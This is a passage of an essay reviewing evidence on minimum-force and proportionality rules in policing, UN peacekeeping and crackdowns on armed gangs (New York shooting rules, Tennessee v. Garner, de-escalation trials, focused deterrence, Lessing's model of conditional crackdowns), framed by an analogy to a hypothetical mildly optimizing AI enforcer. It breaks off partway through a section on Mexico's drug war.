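# Minimum Force and Proportionality Against Determined Adversaries: Evidence from Policing, Peacekeeping and Counterinsurgency, and Its Bearing on a Mildly Optimizing AI Enforcer

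## What rules on force require, and what it means to beat a determined opponent

Police officers, United Nations peacekeepers and soldiers in most modern armies work under rules that limit the force they may use. The rules come from human rights law, the law of war, national courts and commanders' orders. They differ in detail, but most require that people use no more force than the task needs and do no harm out of proportion to what is at stake. People usually defend these limits on moral and legal grounds, but the limits also raise a practical problem, because units that follow them will sometimes face opponents who don't restrain themselves in the same way.

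When a car speeds towards a military checkpoint and does not slow down, the driver may be a bomber, a smuggler, a drunk, or somebody whose brakes have failed. The soldiers have weapons that could stop the car while it is still far away, but the rules usually forbid them to fire yet. A bomber benefits from every second of delay. Whether forces under such rules can still beat armed, committed and adaptive opponents is largely an empirical question, and the evidence comes from policing, peacekeeping and counterinsurgency (a government's fight against an armed rebellion).

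Some of that evidence may also bear on an AI enforcer, a hypothetical AI system that detects and stops violations of a narrow set of rules. A mildly optimizing enforcer would look for a plan that is good enough rather than the most effective one. One proposed design, the quantilizer, picks at random among the better actions in a trusted set. Like a restrained police force, a mildly optimizing enforcer would leave effective options unused while its opponent used all of his. The likeness is partial because rules on force limit harm, while mild optimization limits the search for better plans. Almost no published work compares the two directly, so any conclusion about one drawn from the other is an inference by analogy.

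### Necessity, proportionality and gradation

Necessity means that force is allowed only if no less harmful means would work. *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, a 2022 factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains how this applies to police work. Officers may use force only if persuasion, negotiation and other peaceful means have failed or would fail. Even then, they may use only the least force that achieves their lawful aim, a requirement known as minimum force. Under gradation, which puts both requirements into practice, officers start with a verbal warning and may move to a show of force, then less lethal weapons, then lethal weapons, each only when the step before has failed or plainly would fail.

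Minimum force depends on the aim and need not be small. The United Nations (2017) guidelines for its military peacekeepers define it as the least authorised force that is necessary and reasonable for the objective, and add that in certain circumstances this can be deadly force.

Proportionality is a separate test from necessity, which compares one means with another. Proportionality weighs the harm of the chosen means against what is at stake, so it can forbid an act even when nothing gentler would work. Gaggioli (2013), in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, a report on an ICRC meeting of 22 practitioners and academics, explains that when police use lethal force against a person who poses no imminent threat of death or serious injury, it is disproportionate even if it is the only way to succeed. Officers who cannot catch a fleeing thief must therefore let him escape, at least for the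 time being. Together, the two tests can leave a force with no permitted way to stop a violation, which is the clearest form of the problem a determined opponent creates.

Necessity and proportionality have different meanings in the law of war. Combatants are lawful targets because of their role, and Gaggioli describes the necessity of attacking them as presumed, so soldiers need not establish it for each enemy. Proportionality protects only nearby civilians, not the enemy fighter. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Police would have to arrest a rebel asleep alone in a farmhouse if they could, but on the usual reading of the law of war, soldiers may attack him as he sleeps.

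Article 57 of the same treaty adds duties of precaution. The ICRC explains that attackers who have a choice of objectives must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn the population if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that proves to be unlawful. Civilian deaths can be lawful under these rules, but according to the ICRC only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. What counts as feasible in a given battle remains in dispute. Police precautions have a wider purpose, because officers must plan to avoid using force at all. A clause of Article 51, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, also forbids reprisals against civilians. An army may not shell towns even if its enemy does, so the imbalance between a lawful force and a lawless one is part of the law's design.

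Peacekeepers fall between the two regimes. White (2014), in *The Use of Weapons in Peace Operations*, described their functions as more than law enforcement and less than combat. On White's account, human rights standards normally govern their use of weapons, and the law of war takes over only when they actively fight as combatants.

### The main texts

For police, the central international document is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), the product of a UN congress on crime in Havana. It is not a treaty, though human rights bodies often rely on it when they judge whether a killing by officials was arbitrary. Principles 4 and 5 contain the general duties of last resort and proportion. Principle 9 confines firearms to a short list of cases:

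- defence of oneself or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- prevention of a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life;
- arrest of a person who presents such a danger and resists, or prevention of that person's escape.

Even then, officers may shoot to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Principle 10 requires a clear warning with time to heed it, unless the warning would put someone at undue risk or would be pointless. Under Principle 8, neither political instability nor a public emergency justifies departing from the rules, so an armed group cannot release the police from them by creating a crisis. Under Principle 2, governments should supply shields, helmets, bullet-proof vehicles and a range of weapons. An officer behind armour can safely wait longer before shooting, so how much restraint a force can exercise depends partly on its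 equipment.

American constitutional law sets a lower bar. Since *Graham v. Connor* in 1989, courts have judged police force under the Fourth Amendment by whether it was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how much of an encounter that judgment covers. In 2016 an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, the officer jumped onto the doorsill, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots. The shooting killed Barnes. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including what led up to the shooting. They did not decide whether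 it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, added that when a driver flees, an officer can let the car go and trace it later, chase it, shoot at the tyres, or try to stop it by jumping on or reaching in. Each option endangers someone; police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. Kavanaugh argued that a known practice of letting drivers go would presumably embolden some who might otherwise have hesitated, but he gave no data. His argument also applies only to wavering drivers, since a determined one flees under either policy. Known restraint may thus increase the number of violators without changing the behaviour of the most committed.

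Many American police departments limit force more tightly than the Constitution requires. In *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, Sutton and Dahir (2025) coded the written policies of departments in the 100 largest US cities, collected through 2023. They found that 48% had adopted some version of a necessary-force standard, so roughly half had no written rule of minimum force in the strict sense. 54% made deadly force a last resort, and 79% required officers to attempt de-escalation before using force. These figures cover written policies and don't measure how officers behave. They still give reason to treat American evidence with care, because a result from "the police" may come from a department with strict or loose rules.

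The UN peacekeeping guidelines took effect on 1 February 2017. They supplement each mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when, against whom and at what level they may use force. Such orders can be stricter than the law. One of Gaggioli's experts described limits on force in Afghanistan that went beyond legal requirements in order to win over the population. The UN guidelines address both excessive force and the failure to use force when troops should. They warn that reluctance to use deadly force when the situation warrants it may lead to greater damage or to the failure of the mission, and they make commanders accountable for inaction.

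The definitions reflect that double concern. The guidelines define proportionality as the amount of force reasonable in intensity, duration and magnitude "to decisively counter a hostile act or intent" or achieve another authorised objective. This is closer to a test of whether force is sufficient for the task than to the upper limit that human rights lawyers have in mind, although another paragraph also requires force to be commensurate with the threat. Before using force, peacekeepers must be able to answer yes to four questions. Do the rules of engagement authorise it? Have they exhausted peaceful means, and is the force necessary and proportionate? Do they have the training, equipment and numbers, reserves included, to apply it in a targeted and graduated way? Would inaction lead to death or serious injury, damage to UN property, or harm to the mission's success or credibility?

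A restrained unit can call on a reserve, a stronger force held back in case the unit's own measures fail. The guidelines suggest a company as the quick reaction force at a battalion's location and a platoon at a company's, with further reserves at higher levels. A small patrol can begin gently if it has good reason to expect help.

### Three levels of force at a checkpoint

The guidelines arrange force along a continuum of three levels. Suppose a platoon of peacekeepers with a mandate to protect civilians is manning a marked checkpoint outside a camp for displaced people, and a car approaches fast.

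The lowest level is authoritative presence. Armed soldiers and a vehicle stand in plain view, signs mark the stopping line, and a soldier shouts or signals an order to halt. A driver who had not noticed the checkpoint can then brake, and the soldiers do not need to escalate.

If the car keeps coming, the soldiers may move to non-deadly force, which is neither intended nor likely to cause death or serious injury. The guidelines' examples include tear gas, smoke grenades, soft projectiles and a show of strength by reinforcements or aircraft. Most of these suit crowds better than cars, so a barrier pulled across the road would be the natural choice here.

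Deadly force, the highest level, is a last resort against a hostile act or hostile intent likely to cause death or serious injury. The commander on the scene needs only a reasonable belief that there is hostile intent, and may base it on the capability of the threat, evidence of an intention to attack, and precedent in the mission's area. A car that crashes through the barrier and heads for the queue at the camp gate, a week after another car exploded there, would probably meet this standard, but a car that turns round and flees would not.

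Peacekeepers may skip the lower levels only when an attack, or the threat of one, is so unexpected that even a moment's delay could lead to death or serious injury for them or people under their protection. If the driver had stopped normally and then reached for a detonator, the soldiers would have been allowed to shoot at once.

Gaggioli's experts debated a nearly identical case, set in a civil war with government troops at the checkpoint. They broadly agreed that soldiers who do not know who the driver is must escalate step by step, but disagreed about the legal basis. Some derived the duty from precautions in the law of war, others from police rules, and others from self-defence. Experts who found no such duty in the law of war concluded that this law barred soldiers from using any force against a person of doubtful status, whereas police rules allowed some force to make even a civilian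 obey the checkpoint. Some experts added that troops may decide to use lethal force sooner where attacks are frequent.

Many of the experts saw the escalation as a way to find out whether the driver is a legitimate target. Besides sparing lives, it gives soldiers evidence they would not get by shooting immediately, because they can see whether he carries on past signs, shouts and a barrier. It works less well when innocent people cannot see or understand the warnings, since a drunk or panicking driver may behave just as a bomber would. It also takes time, and an observant opponent can learn the sequence.

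### What counts as beating a determined adversary

Suppose now that the car did carry a bomb. The soldiers stop the act if the car never reaches the camp. They may still fail to catch the actor, if the driver jumps out and escapes on foot. They deter others if the next would-be bomber stays at home. None of this ends the organisation, which may have a second car ready. And the organisation could collapse without lasting peace, if its weapons pass to a rival or nobody governs the district it leaves behind.

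These five results can conflict. Shooting the driver is the surest way to stop him but may bring his group recruits, while letting him run keeps the gate safe but leaves him free to return. The United Nations guidelines contain tasks of all five kinds, including visible patrols, interposition between armed groups and civilians, and temporary detention. Where the mandate allows it, the tasks also include offensive operations to neutralise and disarm armed groups and, after the violence, support for ceasefires and demobilisation. Yet the guidelines give the general objective of force in peacekeeping as "to influence and deter, not necessarily to defeat" those who threaten civilians or UN personnel. A mission can meet that objective while the armed group survives, but an observer who counts surviving armed groups will call the same mission a failure. Much disagreement about whether restraint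 "works" arises because people switch between measures of success without saying so.

A force can prevent violations in three ways, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *g* be what a violator gains if his act succeeds and *s* the chance that it does. Let *p* be the chance that he suffers a penalty and *c* what the penalty costs him. On a simple calculation the attempt is worth making when

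*s* × *g* > *p* × *c*.

Deterrence prevents the act by making the expected cost exceed the expected gain, usually through a higher *p* or *c*. The peacekeeping guidelines define it more narrowly, as a display of willingness, capability and readiness to use force, which can only work on opponents who believe it. Denial prevents the act by making it fail, so that *s* falls towards zero however much the violator is willing to suffer. Incapacitation removes his ability to act, for instance by arrest, disarmament or death, so his calculation no longer matters. The categories overlap in practice. A concrete barrier denies passage, and it may also deter a driver who sees it from a distance.

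A determined adversary is an opponent who keeps violating the rules, and adapts, despite penalties that would stop most people. He may put a very high value on *g*, or care little about *c*; for a suicide bomber, the threat of death hardly counts as a cost. Determination is different from strength, since a lone driver can be determined and a large militia whose members joined for the pay may not be. Adaptation matters as much as commitment, because the force has time to study an opponent who never changes his method and drive *s* down, while one who learns will look for another road or time of day and push *s* back up.

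Minimum force affects these quantities to different degrees. It caps *c* directly. It rules out some ways of lowering *s*, such as shooting at a fleeing car, and favours capture over killing as a means of incapacitation. It has much less effect on *p*, which depends on patrols, informants, cameras and how quickly help arrives. A rule of minimum force therefore hampers enforcement most when fear of severe punishment restrains the opponent, and may hamper it rather little when he responds mainly to the likelihood of being caught or can only be stopped by making his attempts fail.

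## Policing: certainty, numbers and backup in place of severity

A short calculation shows how many violators police must catch, or how many attempts they must foil, to make up for a limit on force.

### The arithmetic of a capped penalty

Suppose that an attempt is sure to succeed and that the violator keeps his gain *g* even if police catch him. A penalty of cost *c*, imposed with probability *p*, then deters him only if

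*p* × *c* > *g*.

Suppose the rules cap the penalty at *k* times the gain. At the cap, *c* equals *k* × *g*, and dividing both sides by *g* leaves

*p* > 1/*k*.

If the penalty only equals the gain (*k* = 1), even certain capture just cancels the gain, so any chance of escape makes the attempt worthwhile. To deter violators, police must catch more than one in three when the penalty is three times the gain (*k* = 3), and more than one in ten when it is ten times the gain (*k* = 10).

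The requirement is lower when capture also takes back the gain, as when police recover stolen goods. The violator then keeps *g* only if he escapes, and the condition becomes *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). A penalty equal to the gain now deters violators as long as police catch more than half of them. Denial also lowers the requirement. If attempts succeed only with probability *s*, and failed attempts carry the same risk of punishment as successful ones, the original condition becomes *p* > *s*/*k*. A lock that defeats half of all burglars therefore halves the detection rate that police need to deter them.

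Deterrence depends on how the violator himself weighs the penalty against the gain. If the worst that police and courts can do to him matters a tenth as much to him as success, *k* is 0.1 and *p* would have to exceed 10, which is impossible for a probability. Deterrence therefore fails against him at any detection rate, even if the penalty is doubled or tripled. Police then have only denial and incapacitation left.

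Minimum force also caps only one part of *c*. It limits what an officer may do during the encounter but not the sentence a court may impose later. A burglar who surrenders at the door may face no force and still spend several years in prison.

English common law once let officers kill a fleeing felon whom they could not otherwise catch. Almost every felony then carried the death penalty, so the officer did no more to the felon than a court would have done. American police inherited the rule, acquired handguns in the 19th century, and in many states kept the rule even after most felonies stopped carrying the death penalty. Police in those states could kill a fleeing car thief whom a judge could have sentenced to only a few years in prison.

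In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court barred police from shooting fleeing suspects who pose no danger. In 1974 a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner in the back of the head as he climbed a fence behind a burgled house. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. Garner had taken a purse and ten dollars. Defenders of the Tennessee law argued that suspects who know they may be shot will submit peacefully, which is a claim about deterrence through a high *c*. The Court replied that the available evidence did not support this claim, and called deadly force "a self-defeating way of apprehending a suspect", since a dead suspect cannot be tried. Officers may still shoot if necessary to prevent the escape of someone they have probable cause to believe threatens serious physical harm.

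In the formula, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *c*, but real offenders seem to respond more to *p*. In his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the risk of apprehension deters crime than that longer sentences do. One likely reason is that impulsive people give little weight to the extra years of a long sentence, which lie far in the future. Nagin's evidence concerns prison terms rather than force during arrests, but it suggests that a police force that gives up severity is giving up the weaker of its two means of deterrence.

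### How police stop people with little force

Most police work involves no force. Shelfer (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics*, cites a national survey in which officers threatened or used non-fatal force in 1.9% of nearly 54 million contacts with the American public in 2020. When officers do use force, they usually push or pull with their hands, arms or body, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Multi-Method Evaluation of Police Use of Force Outcomes* (2016). Officers were injured in 10 to 20% of these events, depending on the agency, and most injuries were bruises, strains and grazes. Few of the people in these figures are determined adversaries. But police also arrest armed robbers and murderers, and they have several substitutes for violence when they do.

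Numbers are the most obvious substitute for severity. A robber who meets one officer may think he can beat or outrun him, but a robber who finds six officers around the building is much less likely to think so. Larger forces also seem to deter crime. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimated that each additional officer in large US cities prevented roughly a tenth of a homicide a year. Cities with more officers also made fewer arrests for serious crimes, which suggests that the effect came from deterrence rather than mass imprisonment. It is less clear that numbers make individual encounters gentler. A 2015 meta-analysis of 44 studies, which Shelfer reviews, found that officers were more likely to use force when more of them were present, though departments also send more officers to calls they expect to be dangerous.

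Containing a violator and waiting works only if he can't hurt anyone in the meantime. If a man with a knife has locked himself alone in a flat, officers can surround it, clear the neighbours out and talk to him through the door. He will get tired, but they can work in shifts. The same delay would be disastrous if he had a wounded hostage or a bomb on a timer.

A patrol officer can use restraint partly because armed response teams, detectives, courts and prisons help incapacitate suspects. If a suspect escapes, she may still arrest him at home a week later. Once he is in handcuffs, the state can keep him off the streets for years without her using force on him again. Police lack much of this support where armed groups control whole neighbourhoods, as they have in Rio de Janeiro and El Salvador.

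### Shooting rules in New York and after *Garner*

The classic test of tightening a police force's rules comes from New York City. In August 1972 the department ordered officers to use only the minimum force consistent with their mission and to try every other reasonable means before firing. The order banned warning shots, and it banned shooting at moving vehicles unless the occupants were using deadly force other than the vehicle itself. A board under the department's highest-ranking officer began to review every shot. *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (Fyfe, 1978) compared police reports from the 85 weeks before the order with those from the 176 weeks after it.

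| Weekly average | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired their guns | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Officers who fired to prevent or end a crime | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Opponents wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Opponents killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The officer injuries in the table come from shootings and serious assaults. Sixteen officers died in such incidents in the 19 months before the order and 14 in the 40 months after it. Enforcement continued, with arrests for violent felonies rising every year from about 30,000 in 1971 to nearly 39,000 in 1975. Reported homicides stayed close to their 1972 level. Many officers had feared that such rules would make colleagues hesitate when their own lives were at risk. If the rules did cause hesitation, any resulting harm was too small to show up in these figures.

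Fyfe's study can't prove that the order made anyone safer, because it had no comparison city and only 19 months of earlier data, during which shootings were climbing steeply. Some decline was likely after such a peak, although by 1973 shooting incidents had dropped below their 1971 level. Assassination attempts on police officers by the Black Liberation Army, a militant group, were also most frequent before the order. Some of the change was only in how officers reported their shots. After the ban on warning shots, Fyfe noticed a sudden increase in officers who reported tripping on a kerb and firing into the air by accident.

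Later figures from New York are weak evidence on whether the 1972 rules made officers safer. A factsheet from the police chiefs' association IACP reports that the number of officers shot and injured fell from 50 in 1973 to one or two a year in 2008–2010, and notes that people have linked the decline to the rules. But the number peaked a year after the rules took effect, and much else about the city changed over the next four decades.

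A similar change followed the *Garner* ruling nationally. In *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force*, Tennenbaum (1994) analysed monthly reports of killings by police from 1976 to 1988 with a model that allowed for existing trends. Killings fell by about 16% after the decision, which Tennenbaum estimated at around 60 deaths a year. The drop was larger in states whose laws the decision had made unconstitutional, as one would expect if the ruling caused it. But killings also fell in the other states, and the decline went beyond the shooting of fleeing suspects. Either the ruling encouraged restraint more widely or something else was changing police behaviour at the same time.

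In both cases, the rules ended shots that were mostly at people running away, but still allowed deadly force against those who threatened life. Neither case therefore shows police defeating dangerous people without deadly force. The force New York gave up had apparently provided little protection.

### Comparisons between departments

Strict rules appear to reduce force in ordinary arrests as well. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) examined 3,340 incidents in three American agencies whose policies differed in strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than officers elsewhere. Because the study covered only three agencies, the effect of policy is hard to separate from the effects of local leadership, training or the people officers meet. Terrill's wider project found no policy that was ideal, or flawed, across all outcomes, according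 to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, *William Terrill*.

In a larger 2016 study, Samuel Sinyangwe, a co-founder of the reform group Campaign Zero, compared 91 large police departments by how many of eight restrictions they had adopted, such as a duty to exhaust alternatives before using deadly force. Departments with more restrictions killed fewer people and lost fewer officers. Shelfer points out that Sinyangwe controlled for other differences between departments only when he analysed killings by police. His results for officers are only correlations, and a quiet suburb with few armed criminals could easily have both strict rules and safe officers.

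Shelfer's study matched written policies to force records in 114 departments and found no evidence that departments with stricter rules used less force. This is only weak evidence that stricter rules have no effect. Factors that usually predict force, such as the make-up of the department, were not statistically significant either, which suggests that the sample was too small to detect anything but large effects. Only 42 departments published data on injuries and deaths. Rules that require fuller reporting can also raise recorded force even when actual force stays the same or falls.

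City-level changes after 2020 give a slightly better comparison, because each city can be compared with its own earlier record. In an undergraduate thesis, *Action or Distraction?*, Chovatia (2025) followed 94 large US cities and found fewer police shootings where departments combined chokehold bans, de-escalation requirements and comprehensive reporting. Results for killings were mixed. Chovatia lacked exact adoption dates and treated 2020 as the starting point everywhere, so other changes in the reforming cities after George Floyd's murder that year could explain part of the result.

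Departments choose their own rules, and this selection affects nearly all the evidence. Walker and Fridell (1992), in *Forces of Change in Police Policy*, surveyed chiefs in the 96 largest cities and found that nearly 70% of departments did not have to change their policies after *Garner* because they had already tightened their rules voluntarily, perhaps because their chiefs expected little trouble from doing so. A department that faced unusually violent opponents might have refused, and its experience would then be missing from the data. Selection can also work the other way, since some departments reform only after a scandal or a run of shootings.

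A written limit on force appears to do little when officers know that their superiors do not want them to follow it. In 1973 Philadelphia limited police shooting to the immediate defence of life, yet shootings rose. Shelfer reports that researchers blamed Mayor Frank Rizzo, a former police commissioner who openly favoured violent policing. After Rizzo left office, a reforming commissioner restored the rule, and shootings fell for the rest of the 1980s.

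### Trials of de-escalation training

Training offers stronger evidence because researchers can assign it at random. The most widely tested course is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum developed. Officers learn to pause before acting, keep their distance, work as a team and talk to people in crisis. The course is meant for encounters with people who are behaving erratically and do not have a firearm, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*.

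In Louisville, Kentucky, 1,049 officers took the course in 2019. Researchers divided the nine patrol divisions into three groups and drew lots for the order of training, so that divisions still waiting could serve as a comparison. After training, the number of people subjected to force fell by 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The police had recorded 80 officer injuries in 2018, so a 36% fall would mean about 29 fewer a year. The trial randomised only three groups, so a local event in one of them could distort the result.

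A similar result in Indianapolis makes chance a less likely explanation for the Louisville findings. In Indianapolis, 1,563 officers in six districts took a shorter, eight-hour version of the training. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports a 19.6% fall in the number of people subjected to force and a 25.2% fall in the number injured. Officer injuries did not rise significantly but, unlike in Louisville, no reduction was reported. A police department can reduce force by enforcing less, without showing more restraint. Arrests did fall in Indianapolis, but by too little to explain the drop in force.

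Researchers in Virginia Beach got less encouraging results when they assigned individual officers to de-escalation training or a control group and then watched hundreds of hours of body-camera footage. Nix, one of the researchers, reports in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that trained officers communicated better but used force just as often. Force is rare, so a trial of this kind can miss a modest reduction. Another possible explanation is that distance and teamwork do more to prevent violence than good communication does, but no trial has compared them directly.

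New Jersey tried ICAT on the largest scale. From 2020 the state combined it with peer-intervention training, a stricter force policy and public reporting, across more than 500 departments with 31,000 officers. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent reduction in force. Officer injuries did not change after the training, but they rose by 15.4% once the whole package was in place, and injuries to members of the public rose by 21.5%. Both increases were roughly in line with a rise in total force reports, so the reforms did not make a typical violent encounter noticeably more dangerous for officers. Because force did not fall in New Jersey, we can learn little from these results about how a reduction in force affects officer safety.

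Together, the trials suggest that police can often use less force against unarmed or lightly armed people without getting hurt more. They have limited relevance to determined adversaries. Someone in a mental health crisis may calm down if officers give him time, but a gunman who has planned an attack will probably use the time to carry it out.

### Did restraint raise crime?

Limits on police force would be hard to justify if they reduced injuries but raised crime. In *Garner*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that nobody had suggested crime had worsened in places with similar limits on shooting. That remark describes the arguments put to the justices and doesn't measure the effect on crime. In New Jersey, serious offences were 13% higher in 2023 than in 2018, and Corsaro and colleagues suggest that the rise in force may reflect greater police activity. Their data cover the pandemic and include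 no comparison state, so the data can't show whether the new policy affected crime.

The clearest contrary finding comes from Mourtgos's *The consequences of restricting police arrest authority*, which followed 105 suspects in a medium-sized city in the western United States for four months before and four months after new limits on officers' power to arrest. Recorded offending rose after the change, and rose further the longer the limits lasted. The sample is small, and something else could have contributed to the increase. Still, the arithmetic predicts this result, because limiting arrests lowers *p* and leaves active offenders free to continue.

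Political arguments about "restraining the police" can easily confuse limits on arrests with limits on force. A department that forbids officers to shoot at a fleeing burglar can still send detectives after him. If it forbids officers to arrest him, they can neither threaten him with a penalty nor detain him to prevent further crimes. Mourtgos's study gives reason to worry about limits on arrests but provides little evidence against limits on force. The two limits overlap when a suspect can escape for good unless an officer uses force, which happens less often when police are better at tracing people afterwards.

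### Focused deterrence of violent groups

Gangs seem hard to deter through certainty because their members expect violence, many have already been to prison, and in many American cities police solve only a minority of shootings. Police can't raise *p* for every offence at once, but they can raise it sharply for a few people and tell them so.

In *When Brute Force Fails* (2009), Mark Kleiman argues for concentrating enforcement. Suppose a city has 20 gangs that each commit one killing a year, and police have the staff for two intensive crackdowns. If police choose their targets at random, each killing carries a one-in-ten chance of a crackdown. If they announce that they will crack down on the next gang to kill, that gang is almost certain to face one, and the others know they could be next. If the warning works, police seldom have to carry it out, so they still have the staff to back it up.

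Boston used a version of it in the mid-1990s under the name Operation Ceasefire. Police, prosecutors and probation officers met gang members and told them that violence by any member would lead to every available legal sanction against the whole group, including drug arrests, strict enforcement of probation and federal prosecution. Social workers and clergy offered help to members who wanted it. Officers did not need permission to use more force, because the threatened penalties came from the courts. *Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (Braga, Kennedy and colleagues, 2001) associated the programme with a 63% fall in the monthly number of youth homicides.

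That figure probably overstates what such programmes usually achieve. Violence was falling across the United States in the 1990s, and although the researchers compared Boston with other cities, the programme was not randomly assigned. In *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control*, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018) pooled 24 evaluations and found an average reduction in crime of about 0.38 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate. Programmes aimed at gangs and similar groups reduced crime the most. But all 24 evaluations were quasi-experiments, and those with more rigorous designs found smaller effects.

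*Changing the Street Dynamic* (Papachristos and Kirk, 2015) made one of the better comparisons, matching Chicago gang factions whose members had attended warning meetings with similar factions that had not. In the following year, the warned factions were involved in 23% fewer shootings, and their members were 32% less likely to be shot. Matching can't rule out hidden differences, such as a faction that attended because its leaders already wanted peace. None of these studies can cleanly separate the effect of the threat from that of the offers of help that came with it.

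The demand police made may be as important as the threat. They asked gangs only to stop shooting, not to disband or stop selling drugs, and most gangs could comply without giving up their income. In the terms of the earlier calculation, *g* was the gain from one more shooting and *c* included the loss of a profitable business, so *k* was large even for hardened criminals. A gang that would fight any attempt to destroy it may obey a narrow rule if it believes that police will come after it for breaking the rule and otherwise leave it alone.

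## Armed criminal groups: conditional and unconditional crackdowns

Boston's police could make a narrow demand of gangs and back it with arrests because officers could reach any street in the city. Police in Rio de Janeiro often lack that access. Traffickers with military rifles openly patrol many of the city's favelas, which are poor, densely built neighbourhoods, and barricade the roads into them, so officers may need an armoured vehicle to serve an arrest warrant.

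Armed criminal groups rarely win gunfights with the state. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2014) reports that in 2007 and 2008, Rio's police killed about 40 civilians for every officer who died. But gunfire delays officers while other members of the group carry off the drugs and cash, and a poorly paid officer may decide that a patrol is not worth the danger.

Armed groups also replace the members they lose. Jailing a burglar stops his burglaries, but when police jail a drug seller, his customers remain and a recruit or a rival takes over. Prison can even strengthen the group. Two of Brazil's most powerful gangs, the Comando Vermelho (Red Command) and the PCC, find new members in overcrowded jails, according to Teletica's *Masacre en dos favelas* (2026).

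Some groups govern territory as well. Rio de Janeiro's state government told Brazil's Supreme Court that the Comando Vermelho moved from bank robbery into cocaine, made favelas its bases, and grew by absorbing or eliminating rivals (Governo do Estado do Rio de Janeiro, 2025). A gang that controls a neighbourhood can tax its shops and punish informers, and it will still be there after the police leave.

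### When fighting back costs nothing extra

Most drug traffickers avoid the police. Lessing, a political scientist, asked why some attack them when traffickers, unlike rebels, do not seek to overthrow the government or secede. He argues that these traffickers fight to change how officials behave, above all to make officers enforce the law less or accept smaller bribes.

In this argument, a gang raided by police can limit its losses by hiding, which means putting its guns away, or by fighting, at the loss of some weapons and lives. If police hit every gang equally hard whatever it does, fighting brings no extra punishment. The gang only has to weigh the weapons and lives it would lose against the drugs and cash it would save, and a harsher crackdown gives it more to save. In a conditional crackdown, police keep their heaviest measures for gangs that shoot, so a gang that holds its fire loses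 less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that shooting at the police halves a gang's losses from raids but adds other losses worth 15 a week, counting guns, ammunition and dead members.

| Police policy | Weekly loss if the gang hides | Weekly loss if it fights | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light raids on every gang | 20 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Hide |
| Heavy raids on every gang | 50 | 25 + 15 = 40 | Fight |
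| Heavy raids on gangs that shoot, light raids on the rest | 20 | 25 + 15 = 40 | Hide |

When police move from light to heavy raids on all gangs, whether or not they shoot, a quiet gang turns violent. If police threaten heavy raids but use them only on gangs that shoot, fighting would double the gang's losses, so it stays quiet.

More generally, let *L* be the loss from heavy raids, *r* the share of it that fighting saves, *A* the cost of fighting, and *d* the discount that police give a gang for hiding. Fighting pays when

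(1 − *r*) × *L* + *A* < (1 − *d*) × *L*,

which simplifies to

*A* < (*r* − *d*) × *L*.

With no discount, raising *L* makes fighting more attractive. If *d* is at least as large as *r*, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and fighting is never worthwhile, however hard the crackdown. In the example, *r* is 0.5, and *d* is 0.6 because light raids take 60% less than heavy ones.

The cost *A* rises as the state adds troops, since a gang needs more guns to hold off more soldiers. In Lessing's model, overwhelming force therefore also makes gangs hide, even if police use it on everyone. He thought few states could afford that much force, and that democratic limits would stop some of those that could.

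Lessing's full model adds corruption. The gang faces an officer who would rather take a bribe than enforce the law, and a crackdown lets her charge more. The gang shoots at officers partly to lower the bribe. In his simulation, a gang under light enforcement stays unarmed, because guns would reduce its loss from a raid only from 24% to 18% of its profits. Under a crackdown, guns reduce the loss from 44% to 28%, so the gang arms itself and fights about 30% of the time. Once a conflict has begun, a harsher crackdown increases the fighting only if officers fear the gang more than they fear punishment for taking bribes. This is likely where most of their colleagues also take bribes.

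Conditional crackdowns are politically awkward because officials have to go easier on unarmed drug dealers and will face accusations of protecting the trade. Police must also work out who did the shooting. If they target whichever gang controls the area where violence breaks out, a rival can stage an attack there to provoke a crackdown on that gang. Lessing notes that Mexican traffickers call this "calentando la plaza", or heating up the turf.

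### Mexico's war and Rio's Pacification

Mexico is Lessing's example of an unconditional crackdown. President Felipe Calderón sent the army against the cartels shortly after taking office in December 2006 and promised to pursue all of them without distinction. Security agencies competed to capture famous leaders, whether or not their groups had been especially violent. Violence between cartels and the state rose about ninefold. In 2011 the government quietly began to concentrate on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel, and the next year the group toned down its public threats. A captured Zetas leader testified that he had ordered his men in Veracruz to lie low during a federal operation.

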